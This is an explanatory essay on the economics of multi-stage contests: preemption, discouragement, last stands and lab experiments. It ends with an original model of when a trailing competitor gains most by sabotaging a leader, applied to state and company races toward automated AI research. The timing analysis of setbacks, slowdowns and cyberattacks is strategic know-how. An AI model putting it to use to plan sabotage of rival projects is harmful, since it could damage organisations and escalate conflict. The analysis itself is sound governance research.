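# Sabotage in races with milestones: when a trailing competitor disrupts the leader, and what this means for AI

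## What is a race with milestones, and what counts as sabotage in one?

A contest is a competition in which each side puts in effort it cannot get back to raise its chance of winning a prize. Patent races, elections, promotion battles inside firms, tennis matches and wars are all contests. Many contests run in stages, so for much of the time one side is ahead and the other has to decide how to respond. The trailing side can work harder, give up, or try to set the leader back. Economists call the last choice sabotage, and they have studied it mostly in offices, laboratories and sports grounds. A narrower and harder question is whether sabotage becomes most attractive just before the leader reaches a step that settles the race.

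In *Dynamic Contests*, a survey of the theory, Konrad (2010) defines a player's payoff as the chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the effort spent. Losing bidders in an ordinary auction keep their money, but a laboratory that loses a contest has still spent its research budget. A contest success function is the rule that turns efforts into chances of winning. Under the lottery rule, a side's chance equals its share of all the effort spent, so a side that supplies a quarter of the effort wins a quarter of the time. Under the all-pay auction rule, the side that spends more effort is certain to win. The lottery rule leaves more room for luck, and this difference matters a good deal for how a side behaves once it has fallen behind.

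### Races and tugs-of-war

A tennis match contains both of the structures that the theory uses, a race and a tug-of-war. The match as a whole is a race, in which each side needs a fixed number of steps to win and keeps every step it completes. In the men's final at Wimbledon, those steps are three sets. A single game that has reached deuce is a tug-of-war, a contest over a single lead. The first player to lead by two points wins the game, and a player who is one point up and loses the next is level again.

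Describing a race between two sides takes two numbers, the steps each side has left. The leader is the side with fewer. A tug-of-war needs only one number, the size of the lead, because any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Pulling forward and pulling the rival back are therefore the same act. In a race between laboratories, one laboratory's progress does not undo the other's, so a laboratory that wants to set its rival back has to take a separate action, which takes additional effort.

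It is easy to confuse a race with a tug-of-war when reading the literature. Konrad and Kovenock (2005) credit Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, with the first formal look at the tug-of-war, which they used to model competition in research and development. That model is reasonable if only the gap between two firms matters. But it has no separate act to call sabotage, so we can't infer from how hard a laggard pulls in a tug-of-war alone whether a laggard in a race would attack.

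### Milestones and hazards

A milestone is a stage of progress that changes the rest of the race. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models a two-stage patent race in which a firm must finish research before it can begin development. Finishing research gives the firm an "intermediate result", which has no value on its own but is necessary to win the race.

Some milestones are decisive, meaning that reaching one settles who wins, and these can come some way before the finish. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes two firms that would both lose money if both carried on to the end. Each must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable design, and each learns at once when the other has succeeded. For some costs and prizes, once one firm makes the preliminary invention, the other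 quits. The race is then over, even though the remaining firm still has to develop the design and get the patent.

Progress in these models is partly luck, which theorists describe with a hazard, the chance that an event happens at the next step given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a laboratory's hazard of a breakthrough is 10% a month. At the start, its chance of a breakthrough in the first month is 10%, but its chance of having it in the second month is only 9%, because the breakthrough may already have happened. If the first month passes without success, the chance for the second month is 10% again. Grossman and Shapiro let each firm choose its hazard, and raising it by a given amount costs more the higher it already is.

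The model needs milestones so that one firm can be ahead of another. If there is only one step, and the hazard depends only on what a firm spends today, a firm that has worked for nine years is no closer to finishing than one that started this morning with the same budget. Fudenberg and colleagues say that earlier models built this way do not describe a race. They make a lead possible either by letting the hazard grow with experience or by dividing the work into stages.

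### Solving the last stage first

How hard a side competes for a step depends on what the step is worth, which depends on what happens afterwards. Backward induction therefore starts at the end of the race, where nothing follows, and works back.

A and B compete for a prize worth 1 in a series of battles under the lottery rule, and the first to win two battles takes the prize. If each needs one more win, the next battle decides the whole prize. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing only its own effort, each puts in effort worth a quarter of the prize and wins half the time. Being in that position is therefore worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to each.

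One step earlier, A needs one more victory and B needs two. If A wins the next battle, it has the prize; if it loses, it is in the tie just described, worth 1/4. A is therefore fighting for the difference, 3/4. B gets nothing if it loses and reaches the tie if it wins, so it is fighting for only 1/4. Konrad stops here, concluding that A spends more and wins more often. Under the standard solution for a lottery contest with unequal stakes, A spends 9/64, B spends 3/64, and A wins the battle three times in four. The position is worth 43/64 to A and 1/64 to B. At the start of the race, each side therefore fights for the difference between leading and trailing, 42/64, and spends a quarter of that.

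| Steps left (A, B) | A's effort | B's effort | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 2 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 2, 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The same race goes differently under the all-pay auction rule. When each side has one step left, the two together spend on average as much as the prize is worth, so the tie is worth nothing to either. When B is trailing, winning the next battle would only bring it back to that tie, so it spends nothing and the winner of the first battle wins the race.

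### What counts as sabotage

Sabotage means using effort or resources to reduce a rival's progress without adding to one's own. Its opposite is productive effort, which advances one's own side. In the 1890s John H. Patterson, head of the National Cash Register Company, employed men to follow rival salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. This was almost purely sabotage, because the men did not sell Patterson's machines.

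Much hostile behaviour falls outside the definition. An athlete who takes drugs is cheating, but he improves his own performance without worsening anyone else's. A firm that steals a design helps itself, but its rival still has the design. A firm that works so fast that its competitor gets discouraged does slow the competitor, but only by making progress itself. Hiring away a rival's best engineer both helps the firm and hurts the rival, so whether it counts as sabotage depends on whether the firm would have hired her even if she had nothing to contribute. Sabotage can also be legal, as when a firm files a lawsuit only to delay a competitor's product.

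The table above shows why sabotaging a rival differs from advancing oneself in a race. B has two steps left and A has one, a position worth 0.02 to B. Suppose B gets one chance to act outside the battles, and neither competitor can do so again. If B completes a step of its own, the race is tied at one step each, worth 0.25 to B. If B instead destroys the step that A has completed, the race is tied at two steps each, worth 0.18 to B. In a tug-of-war, both acts would lead to the same position. The attack also lowers the value of A's position by about 0.49, three times what B gains, and the difference is lost because both compete harder when the race is tied. These figures leave out the resources B would use in the attack and any retaliation. The models of Grossman and Shapiro and of Fudenberg and colleagues don't allow such attacks, since a firm can change only its own research.

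A setback is sabotage that removes progress already made, by destroying a completed step. A slowdown instead lowers the hazard, and so the speed of later progress. The two can cause the same average delay but have different effects on the chance of an early finish. Suppose the leader has one step left, can complete at most one step a month, and has a hazard of 10% a month, so it needs ten months on average. A slowdown that halves the hazard raises the average to twenty months, as does a setback that forces the leader to repeat one equally hard step. But the chance that the leader finishes within three months, which is 27% without interference, falls to 14% after the slowdown and to under 3% after the setback. A laggard that needs to be sure of a little more time would therefore much prefer the setback. Timing also matters, because a leader near the finish has a lot of completed work to lose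 and little remaining work to slow.

Eliminating a rival removes all its past and future progress, whereas a setback or slowdown leaves it in the race, able to recover and perhaps to retaliate. Elimination ends the race if there were only two competitors; otherwise the remaining ones continue.

### The last chance, or too late to care

The question has become pressing for AI because some people expect a decisive milestone in its development. They most often name automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers with little or no human help. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that even a tenfold speed-up from such automation would compress a decade of AI development into a year, and that the first state to achieve it might keep its advantage indefinitely. They think that merely pursuing this breakthrough could tempt rivals "to act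 before their window closes". They propose to base deterrence on that temptation through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that seeks dominance through AI must expect others to sabotage the attempt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategic scenarios, adds that such a standoff stays stable only while states can both see and damage each other's projects. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a related problem for companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two AI firms that can speed up or pause but cannot attack each other, and whose shared risk of disaster grows with the gap between their technology and the state of safety. Restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its internal progress for longer.

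The window for sabotage closes when the leader finishes, because there is then nothing left to disrupt. A laggard that attacks early may waste resources stopping a leader that would have failed anyway, and waiting lets it learn more before it decides. On this reasoning, the laggard attacks hardest when the leader is about to succeed, because that is its last chance.

The opposite expectation is equally plausible. When the leader is about to finish, a laggard may be so far behind that it has stopped making any effort. A successful attack would only return it to a race that takes further effort and that it will probably lose. Theorists call this fall in effort the discouragement effect, and a burst of extra effort on the brink of defeat a last stand. Konrad describes tug-of-war models that produce each. If only a prize is at stake, a laggard under the all-pay auction rule gives up as soon as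 it is behind. If defeat hurts the loser more than victory benefits the winner, the side close to defeat fights so hard that its rival gains nothing by pushing it to that point. Neither result is about sabotage as a separate act, so they make both expectations plausible but don't show which is right.

Which expectation holds probably depends more on the laggard's distance from the finish than on the leader's. In the small race above, B was one step from a tie, and a single setback to the leader made B's position more than ten times as valuable. A laggard with nine steps to go would gain much less from the same attack. The kind of sabotage available matters too, because setbacks can destroy more progress late in the race, while slowdowns can delay more of it early on. A third competitor also changes the incentive to attack, since the attacker bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with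 everyone else chasing the leader.

A laggard can wait until the last moment to strike only if it can tell when that moment has come. Grossman and Shapiro assume that every firm knows at once when its rival has passed the first stage, though they concede that a lag would be realistic. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies firms that make their interim breakthroughs in private and choose whether to disclose them, which is closer to how a secretive laboratory behaves. A leader is out of reach once its lead is too large for sabotage to undo. If that happens before the leader reaches the milestone, the last useful moment for an attack also comes before the milestone, perhaps at a point where neither side notices anything special.

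## Do laggards give up or fight harder as the leader nears the finish?

Sabotage takes effort, so a laggard will attempt it only if it still thinks the race is worth some effort. In most models of staged races where competitors can only work on their own progress, the laggard cuts its effort sharply once it has fallen behind, and in several it quits. The exceptions depend on details such as how much defeat hurts and whether a stage brings any reward of its own. In laboratory experiments, however, people keep fighting in positions where in theory they should give up.

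### Preemption and leapfrogging

Fudenberg and colleagues derive the harshest result for laggards from a race without stages. Two firms look for the same discovery, and each firm's chance of making it at any moment depends only on how long it has been working. A lone firm would make a profit, but two firms that both stayed until the discovery would lose money. If one firm starts slightly earlier, the later firm drops out before spending anything, even though discovery is partly luck and its chances of winning may be almost as good as the leader's.

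To see why, suppose both firms stay in. Research loses money at first, because the hazard is low, and pays only once a firm has enough experience. The leader will be the first to reach the point where it can break even against a rival that never quits, and from then on it will certainly stay. The laggard, with less experience, would still lose money by staying then, so it must leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the laggard knows it can't outlast the leader and has no reason to bear the early losses. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption because a head start of any size is enough, and ε is the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small amount.

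To stay in, the laggard needs some chance of leapfrogging, which means overtaking the leader in accumulated knowledge and becoming the favourite. Dividing the race into stages can provide that chance. In the two-stage race described earlier, a firm that is behind in research may still make the preliminary invention first, and the original leader may then quit. But once the leader has put enough time into the first stage, it would carry on even if its rival made the preliminary invention first. Making it first is then worth less to the laggard, which for some costs and prizes drops out at exactly that point.

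A laggard can also leapfrog the leader if the leader sees the laggard's progress only after a delay. In a model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm can advance one step per period at a low cost or two steps at a higher cost, without knowing what its rival is doing in that period. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more accumulated research wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a slow period costs 10 and a fast one costs 30. The leader has one step left and the laggard has two. If the leader were sure to go slowly, the laggard could tie by going fast, spending 30 for an even chance at 100, which is worth 50 on average. If the leader were sure to go fast, the laggard would quit, and the leader could then have won by going slowly and saved 20.

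Both firms therefore have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium the leader goes slowly 60% of the time and the laggard tries to catch up 40% of the time. The laggard draws level in 24% of races and wins 12%, and on average its winnings just cover its costs. A laggard two steps behind can't draw level in one period, so it drops out, even if the prize is larger. A laggard one step behind can stay in the race because the leader sees its progress late, and as that delay shrinks towards zero, it always quits too.

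### How a race with luck fades

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers let competitors take turns and choose any amount of effort. A large enough lead again makes the laggard quit at once. Their 1987 paper adds chance to every step, and the laggard then keeps making some effort, though generally less than the leader. Both try harder the closer together they are.

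The lottery race from the previous section behaves similarly. The table below extends it to three victories and sets the prize at 100.

| Steps left (leader, laggard) | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Laggard's chance of winning the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 (tied) | 17.5 | 17.5 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 11.9 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 1, 3 | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| 2, 2 (tied) | 16.4 | 16.4 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 13% |
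| 1, 1 (tied) | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50% |

A side that loses the first battle cuts its effort from 17.5 to 2.7, and if it also loses the next one, its effort falls almost to zero. The leader reduces its effort too, because it needs very little to beat a rival that is barely trying.

But in this race the laggard fights harder near the finish if it has kept up with the leader. When it stays one step behind while the leader goes from two steps left to one, its effort rises from 2.7 to 4.7. This is because winning the next battle would now bring it to a tie with one battle left, worth 25, whereas before it would have reached a tie with two left, worth only 18. Its effort is still only a third of the leader's.

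A fixed deadline does little to help a laggard. In *To Fight or to Give Up?*, two players watch each other's position in real time, and whoever is ahead at the deadline wins. Both exert high effort while they are level, but their effort collapses quickly once one takes the lead, so a larger prize or more able players do not necessarily raise total effort.

### When drawing level is worth nothing

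Under the all-pay auction rule, where the higher effort always wins, the laggard is completely discouraged. Suppose a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100 is tied at one battle each, and the rival picks its effort at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. An effort of 30 then wins 30% of the time, so the average winnings of 30 only offset the effort. The same is true of any other effort up to 100. In equilibrium both sides randomise this way, and their efforts average 50 each, which together equal the value of the prize. A laggard trailing 0–1 therefore has nothing to gain by drawing level, and the leader takes the second battle practically unopposed.

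The laggard is discouraged by the effort it would still need to win, even though it would win half the time from a tie. In *Winner's Effort in Multi-Battle Team Contests*, Barbieri and Serena (2024) explain that the laggard expects to need more future effort than the leader in order to win. Building on work by Fu, Lu and Pan, they study teams in which a different member fights each battle and bears only the effort of that battle. At 0–1, winning the next battle rather than losing it raises the trailing team's chance of winning the contest from zero to a half, and the leading team's from a half to one. Both players therefore have the same amount at stake, so with equal costs of effort they try equally hard and discouragement disappears. As this predicts, earlier matches in professional squash team tournaments don't affect the result of the current one. A laboratory experiment also broadly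 supports the prediction, although individual efforts depart from it somewhat.

Discouragement also disappears when each side has a fixed budget that it can use only in the contest, because anything left unspent is worthless. A trailing laboratory is probably in a similar position if it expects new investors or a government to pay for the later stages.

The laggard may also want the prize more than the leader does. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, solve the race under the all-pay auction rule for sides that value winning differently. In a battle with unequal stakes, the side with the smaller stake has a chance of winning equal to half the ratio of its stake to the other's. Suppose the laggard needs two more victories and values the prize at 100, while the leader needs one and values it at 40. If the laggard ties the race, the decider has stakes of 100 for the laggard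 and 40 for the leader, which makes the tie worth 60 to the laggard. The stakes in the next battle are therefore 60 for the laggard and 40 for the leader. The laggard wins that battle two times in three and the decider four times in five, so it wins the race 53% of the time.

In this model, the favourite is the side for which the prize is worth more per remaining step, so a competitor that is behind isn't always the underdog. A side with half the cost per unit of effort behaves as if the prize were worth twice as much. The result also depends on what each side still has to gain, since neither can recover what it has already spent. If two sides value the prize almost equally and need three victories each, either could in rare cases spend nearly three times what the prize is worth to it.

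In Konrad and Kovenock's separate paper on the tug-of-war, where each battle the laggard wins cancels one of the leader's, the two sides still fight only around the point where the advantage would change hands. Past that point, the weaker side concedes the remaining battles. If one side values victory more, the fighting moves away from the halfway point, because that side will keep fighting from further behind.

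### Rewards before the finish

These laggards all compete for a single prize at the end. But a stage of research may also pay off by itself, for instance by cutting the cost of a firm's other products. Konrad and Kovenock add a prize for winning each battle to their model, and even a small one keeps every laggard in the race.

Suppose the final prize is 100 and winning each battle earns 10. A laggard one step behind is fighting only for the 10, because reaching a tie has no further value. The leader is fighting for 110, because if it lost, it would also lose a lead worth 100. The laggard wins 4.5% of these battles. When the laggard is two steps behind, the leader would still be ahead after losing a battle, and its remaining lead would still be worth 100. Both sides are therefore fighting for only 10, and each wins half the time. Together they spend 10 on average, compared with 5.5 when the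 gap is one step and 110 when they are tied.

A laggard that is far behind can therefore win several battles in a row while the leader makes little effort, but the leader fights hard once the laggard has nearly caught up. The laggard's chances of winning the race stay poor. If it has three steps left and the leader has one, it wins about 1% of the time. An outside observer who measured effort or recent progress would see a lively contest and could easily mistake it for a close one.

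Racing models of AI companies increasingly include rewards of this kind. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms earns profits throughout the race, and those profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A firm that has fallen behind would still gain from moving forward, whether or not it caught up. But active firms in this model all advance at the same speed, and a firm falls behind only by stopping for good, so we can't use the model to predict how hard a trailing AI company would work. It does suggest that a winner-take-all prize is a strong assumption for companies that sell their products along the way.

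*Keep On Fighting* (Clark, Nilssen and Sand, 2014) studies a series of all-pay contests in which winning one contest gives an advantage over the rival in later ones. At some stage in the series, the laggard's expected effort is higher than its rival's, even though being at a disadvantage as well as behind ought to discourage it.

### Last stands

In the models so far, a competitor that quits misses out on the prize but suffers no further penalty. Defeat is often worse than that. A firm may go bankrupt or a government may fall, and either would spend resources to delay it. Gelder (2014), in *From Custer to Thermopylae*, adds a penalty for losing to the staged race and lets competitors discount the future, so that they care less about a loss the later it comes. In his model, the laggard makes a last stand to avoid the penalty, and the leader defends its lead when the laggard threatens it. The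 race tends to stay close when the penalty is large compared with the prize, but the leader tends to win by a wide margin when the prize is larger than the penalty.

The best-of-three contest shows why both ingredients matter. Let V be the prize, L the loser's penalty and d the discount factor, the share of its value a payoff keeps when it comes one battle later. At 1–1, the winner of the last battle gets V and the loser gets −L, so each side is fighting for V + L. Together they spend that much, as before, so the tie is worth −L to each.

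At 0–1, the laggard incurs the penalty L now if it loses. If it wins, it reaches a tie, which is just as bad as losing but comes one battle later, so it is worth −dL today. The laggard is therefore fighting for the difference, (1 − d)L. The leader gets V if it wins and falls back to the same tie if it loses, so it is fighting for V + dL. The table shows what happens when the prize is 100 and the penalty is 200.

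| Discount factor d | Laggard fights for | Leader fights for | Laggard's chance in the next battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 290 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 260 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 160 | 140 | 56% |

In the top row, the laggard gives up even though the penalty is twice the prize. Winning at 0–1 would only delay its defeat, and a competitor that doesn't discount gains nothing from delay. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the discount factor is 0.95 if the battles are about six months apart, and 0.5 only if they are about seven years apart. When stages are quick, a laggard is therefore unlikely to fight just to delay defeat, unless it is unusually desperate to do so, as a government that expects to lose power within the year might be.

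Even when the laggard fights, it gains nothing on average. With a factor of 0.5, it makes no effort half of the time, and its average effort overall is 25, which exactly cancels the value of its chance to draw level. The leader's lead would be worth 100 if the laggard gave up, but against a laggard that fights, the leader has to exert an average effort of 50 and still loses one battle in four, which leaves the lead worth nothing. The leader would therefore give up a lot to make defeat less frightening to its rival.

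The tug-of-war with a painful defeat, described in the previous section, is even worse for the leader, because the laggard's resistance can make trying to win pointless. Both results require that defeat take away something the laggard could have kept, or kept for longer, by staying out of the race. If the laggard loses only its hope of winning, the discouragement effect returns.

### What people do in the laboratory

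Firms rarely publish how much effort they put into each stage of a race, so the cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which people compete for money. In *Multi-Battle Contests*, Mago and Sheremeta (2016) ran the best-of-three contest under the all-pay auction rule, with no penalty for losing and no prize for single battles. In theory, subjects should bid heavily in the first battle and hardly at all in the second, and the contest should always end there. In an early count, 38% of contests went to a third battle. Subjects bid less than predicted in the first battle, more than predicted afterwards, and more in total.

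According to Mago and Sheremeta, subjects seem to enjoy winning for its own sake, which would explain why they overspend. Subjects also seem to decide first how much to spend altogether, then how many battles to contest and how much to bid in each, which would explain why they spread their bids so evenly.

Enjoyment alone probably doesn't explain the third battles. If it comes from winning the whole contest, it only makes the final prize larger, and a laggard at 0–1 should still give up. If it comes from winning each battle, it acts like an intermediate prize, but under Konrad and Kovenock's formula, subjects would have to value winning one battle at more than three times the money at stake for laggards to win the second battle 38% of the time. It seems more likely that many subjects never worked backwards from the end of the contest, and so didn't notice that drawing level was worth so little.

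Experiments under the lottery rule also show people fighting too hard, though the laggard has some reason to continue under that rule. Zizzo (2002) tested a patent race similar to that of Harris and Vickers (1987), in which two players each needed ten steps to win, and subjects competed more aggressively than predicted. Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2013) ran a best-of-three contest and varied the prize for each battle and the role of luck. Subjects spent too much, but they did respond to incentives. Battle prizes raised effort, a larger role for luck lowered it, and both made a third battle more likely, as the theory predicts.

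Mago and Sheremeta (2017), in *New Hampshire Effect*, compare battles fought one after another with battles fought all at once. They find evidence that winning the first battle gives a strategic advantage. So the discouragement effect exists in the laboratory, but it is weaker than the all-pay model implies.

Deck and Sheremeta found a similar departure from theory in the tug-of-war. Subjects often bid less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later ones, and bids tended to rise the longer the tug-of-war went on. Carelessness alone would not easily explain this rise.

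*Dynamic behavior and player types in majoritarian multi-battle contests* (Gelder and Kovenock, 2015) is the most direct test of last stands. Pairs of subjects competed under the all-pay auction rule to be first to win four battles. In one version the loser paid a penalty, and in the other the loser only missed the prize. In theory, the laggard should make a last stand in the first version and surrender in the second. The combined results support this unevenly. When Gelder and Kovenock sorted subjects by how they played, some made last stands and some surrendered, and the share of each varied with the importance of the penalty. But the most common behaviour, which the theory doesn't predict, was to escalate, raising effort as the contest went on.

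Subjects were also typically more aggressive in a given position if they had reached it by winning a battle rather than losing one. In the models, how a player reached a position should make no difference, because only the remaining steps count. A laggard that has just narrowed the gap may therefore be more dangerous than one that has just fallen back to the same distance.

Fighting on can reduce a player's earnings. In *Three-player round-robin tournaments in the lab*, Lauber, March and Sahm (2026) had three players meet in pairs, one match after another, under either the lottery rule or the all-pay auction rule. Under the all-pay auction rule, theory predicts that the player who competes in the last two matches will be discouraged when first meeting the loser of the opening match. Subjects in that position held back much less than predicted, apparently because they hoped to exploit an opponent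 shaken by defeat. For many of them, both sides then fought the last match like a final, which cut these subjects' earnings considerably.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to firms or governments. Laboratory contests last minutes and the sums are small, so the pleasure of winning can easily outweigh the money. A firm that keeps losing eventually has to explain itself to its investors or runs out of cash, and laboratory subjects face no such pressure. But the people who run a trailing project may have staked their careers on it while spending someone else's money, which could make them even less willing to quit. Given the experiments, it is risky for a leader to assume that a rival has stopped trying merely because continuing is no longer profitable.

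## When does striking the leader pay most for a single laggard?

A laggard that can hold an attack in reserve usually does best to wait until the leader is one step from winning. This holds only if the laggard can see the leader's progress and the attack sets the leader back. An attack that only slows the leader works better early. If the chance to attack comes only once and can't be saved for later, it is also often worth more when it comes earlier. Economists have published few models of this choice, so the race below is an original illustration.

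The leader needs m more steps to win and the laggard needs n. Each side is equally likely to take the next step, whatever the score, so for now neither can try harder or give up. The laggard may attack once, between steps. The attack costs the laggard a share c of the prize and sets the leader back one step, so the leader then needs m + 1. It always works and takes effect immediately, and the leader can't repair the damage or retaliate.

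### A chance that comes only once

Suppose the laggard can attack only now. The attack changes the winner only if the leader has completed exactly m steps when the laggard completes its last one. Without the attack, the leader would already have won by then, but with it the leader still needs one more step.

Such a race takes m + n steps, and the last one is the laggard's. The leader's m steps can fall anywhere among the other m + n − 1, and each particular order has a chance of 1/2^(m+n). The attack therefore raises the laggard's chance of winning by

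C(m + n − 1, m) / 2^(m+n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. With m = 1 and n = 2, the leader's one step can come first or second, so the gain is 2/8, or 0.25.

| Laggard's steps left | Gain at m = 1 | Gain at m = 2 | Gain at m = 3 | Gain at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | | | |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.188 | | |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.156 | |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.117 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

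A laggard with n steps left gains most from striking when the leader is only one or two steps ahead (m = n − 1 or n − 2), because a single step is then most likely to decide the race. With five steps left, the laggard gains 0.137 by striking at m = 3 or 4, but only 0.078 at m = 1. With ten steps left, it gains 0.093 at m = 8 or 9 and just 0.005 at m = 1.

A laggard still gains more from striking the leader when both are close to the finish. If it is one step behind, its gain rises from 0.137 when it has five steps left to 0.25 when it has two.

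### A strike the laggard can save

Now suppose the laggard can use its one attack at any time. The leader has two steps left and the laggard three. If the laggard strikes at once, the leader needs three more steps to win. If the laggard waits to strike until the leader has one step left, the leader still needs three in total, one before the attack and two after it, so the laggard's chance of winning is the same. But in some races the laggard wins before the leader gets that far and never has to pay for the attack. The same argument works for any m above 1, so waiting until m = 1 is never worse.

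The table compares four plans from this position when the attack costs 0.15 of the prize. The last column is the chance of winning minus the average cost, with the prize counted as 1.

| Laggard's plan | Chance of winning | Chance of paying for the attack | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never strike | 31% | 0% | 0.313 |
| Strike at once | 50% | 100% | 0.350 |
| Strike as soon as the leader has one step left | 50% | 88% | 0.369 |
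| Strike when the leader has one step left, but only if the laggard has two or fewer | 47% | 63% | 0.375 |

The last plan is the best one, even though it wins less often. Once the leader has one step left, waiting is dangerous because half the time the leader wins the race on the next step. But a laggard with three steps to go would probably lose even after a successful attack, so it does better to wait and spend resources on an attack only if it wins the next step.

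Comparing a strike now with a strike one step later gives the exact rule. At m = 1, striking with n steps left is worth (n + 2)/2^(n+1) − c. Holding back gives the laggard an even chance of surviving to strike with n − 1 steps left, which is worth (n + 1)/2^(n+1) − c/2. Striking now is better if c is below 1/2^n, so the limit is 1/4 at n = 2. The limit is also 1/4 at n = 1, where the laggard can't wait for a later step and the attack raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4. At c = 0.15, the laggard therefore strikes at n = 2 and holds back at n = 3.

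The limit falls quickly for laggards further back. For a last-moment attack to be worthwhile, it must cost less than about 3% of the prize when the laggard has five steps left, and less than 0.1% when it has ten. So a laggard attacks at the last moment if it is close behind, and otherwise lets the leader win.

A laggard that can attack repeatedly at the same cost is dangerous from much further behind than one that can attack only once. It can knock the leader back every time the leader comes within one step of the finish, until it wins the race itself. This takes n + 1 attacks on average. At m = 1, and for any n of two or more, it is worth starting if c is below 1/(n + 2). A laggard with five steps left would therefore accept a cost of up to 14% of the prize for each attack.

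### Slowdowns reward an early start

A slowdown affects only the steps still to come, so it helps the laggard less the later it begins. Suppose the laggard has three steps left, and a slowdown cuts the leader's chance of winning each later step from 1/2 to 1/3. The laggard's chance of winning the race rises by 0.290 if the slowdown begins when the leader also has three steps left, by 0.280 if the leader has two left, and by 0.171 if the leader has one left.

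Saving a slowdown for later is usually a mistake as well. Suppose the leader has two steps left, the laggard has three, and a slowdown has a cost of 0.15. Using it at once gives the laggard an expected payoff of 0.443, compared with 0.336 for waiting until the leader has one step left. Waiting avoids the cost in one race out of eight, but lowers the laggard's chance of winning from 59% to 47%.

Most of the gain depends on the slowdown lasting. If the leader recovers its speed after one step, the gain at m = 3 shrinks from 0.290 to 0.063.

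The slowdown also has to hit the leader harder than the laggard. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM-style threats of mutual sabotage would likely slow both sides, and that it is implausible they would stop AI progress for good. If both sides slow down equally, each is still as likely as the other to take the next step. The laggard gains time, which it may value for other reasons, but its chance of winning stays the same.

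### When both sides choose their effort

Fixed odds leave out the discouragement effect. The lottery race in the earlier sections includes it, because both sides choose how hard to fight each battle. The next table adds one unexpected setback to that race. The middle column shows the gain in the laggard's chance of winning with fixed odds, and the right-hand column shows the gain in the value of its position in the lottery race, after subtracting its later effort.

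| Steps left (leader, laggard) | Gain with fixed odds | Gain when both choose effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 2, 3 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 1, 3 | 0.19 | 0.006 |

The setback still helps the laggard a lot when it produces a tie. In the last row, the setback leaves the laggard one step behind, where it has little reason to try, so the attack gains it almost nothing. A laggard two steps behind would therefore have very little reason to strike at the last moment, even if the attack took little effort.

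A tie also has a drawback, because both sides fight hardest when they are level. Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey of the economics, *Sabotage in Contests* (2015), describes a model by Kräkel (2005) in which two players first choose whether to help or sabotage each other and then choose their effort. A player may help the opponent, because an unequal contest is less intense and so requires less effort from both.

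When competitors choose their effort, the laggard also has less reason to strike as soon as the leader has one step left. Suppose the laggard has two steps left and an attack that costs 0.15, which it can use now or save. Under fixed odds it should strike now. In the lottery race, striking produces a tie worth 0.18, or 0.03 after the cost, while fighting the next battle with the attack in reserve is worth 0.06. If the laggard wins that battle, the race is tied at one step each, and the attack would then put the laggard in front. So the attack may come from a competitor that has just caught up.

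### What can go wrong with waiting

The laggard may fail to notice when the leader reaches m = 1. In the earlier table, waiting was worth only 0.025 more than striking at once. If the laggard has more than a 40% chance of missing the moment altogether, it should strike immediately. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says rival states can probably see a good deal of each other's AI progress as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. Seeing a rival's progress also isn't enough to time the strike if nobody knows how many steps remain.

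Attacks also take time to work. If this attack takes effect only after the next step, a laggard that launches it at m = 1 is too late half the time. Launching at m = 2 loses nothing. For each further step of delay, the laggard has to launch one step earlier to be safe.

The laggard may also lose its means of attack while it waits. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) study this problem in *Timing of cyber conflict* for states that have found a weakness in a rival's computers. They define persistence as the chance that a means of attack will still work next year if left unused, and stealth as the chance that it will still work after use. The stakes, or what an attack would achieve, vary from year to year. The attacker knows this year's stakes but only the odds for later years, so its best policy is to attack whenever the stakes pass some threshold.

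In their example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, a payoff next year is worth 90% of one today, and stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is 10%, the attacker should strike whatever the stakes. At 80% it should wait for stakes of at least 3, and at 100% for stakes of at least 4. The attacker also has more reason to wait when stealth is low, because using the weakness is then likely to destroy it, and when stakes are usually small but occasionally enormous.

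A decisive milestone creates stakes of that last kind, since an attack just before it can be worth far more than one afterwards. Axelrod and Iliev make a similar point about Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Once Iran could make nuclear weapons, they argue, further delays would have been worth much less. But their model draws the stakes at random each year, so it has no leader moving towards a finish after which attacks are useless. Another objection, from a post on a University of Kent blog, is that users of the model must guess probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure.

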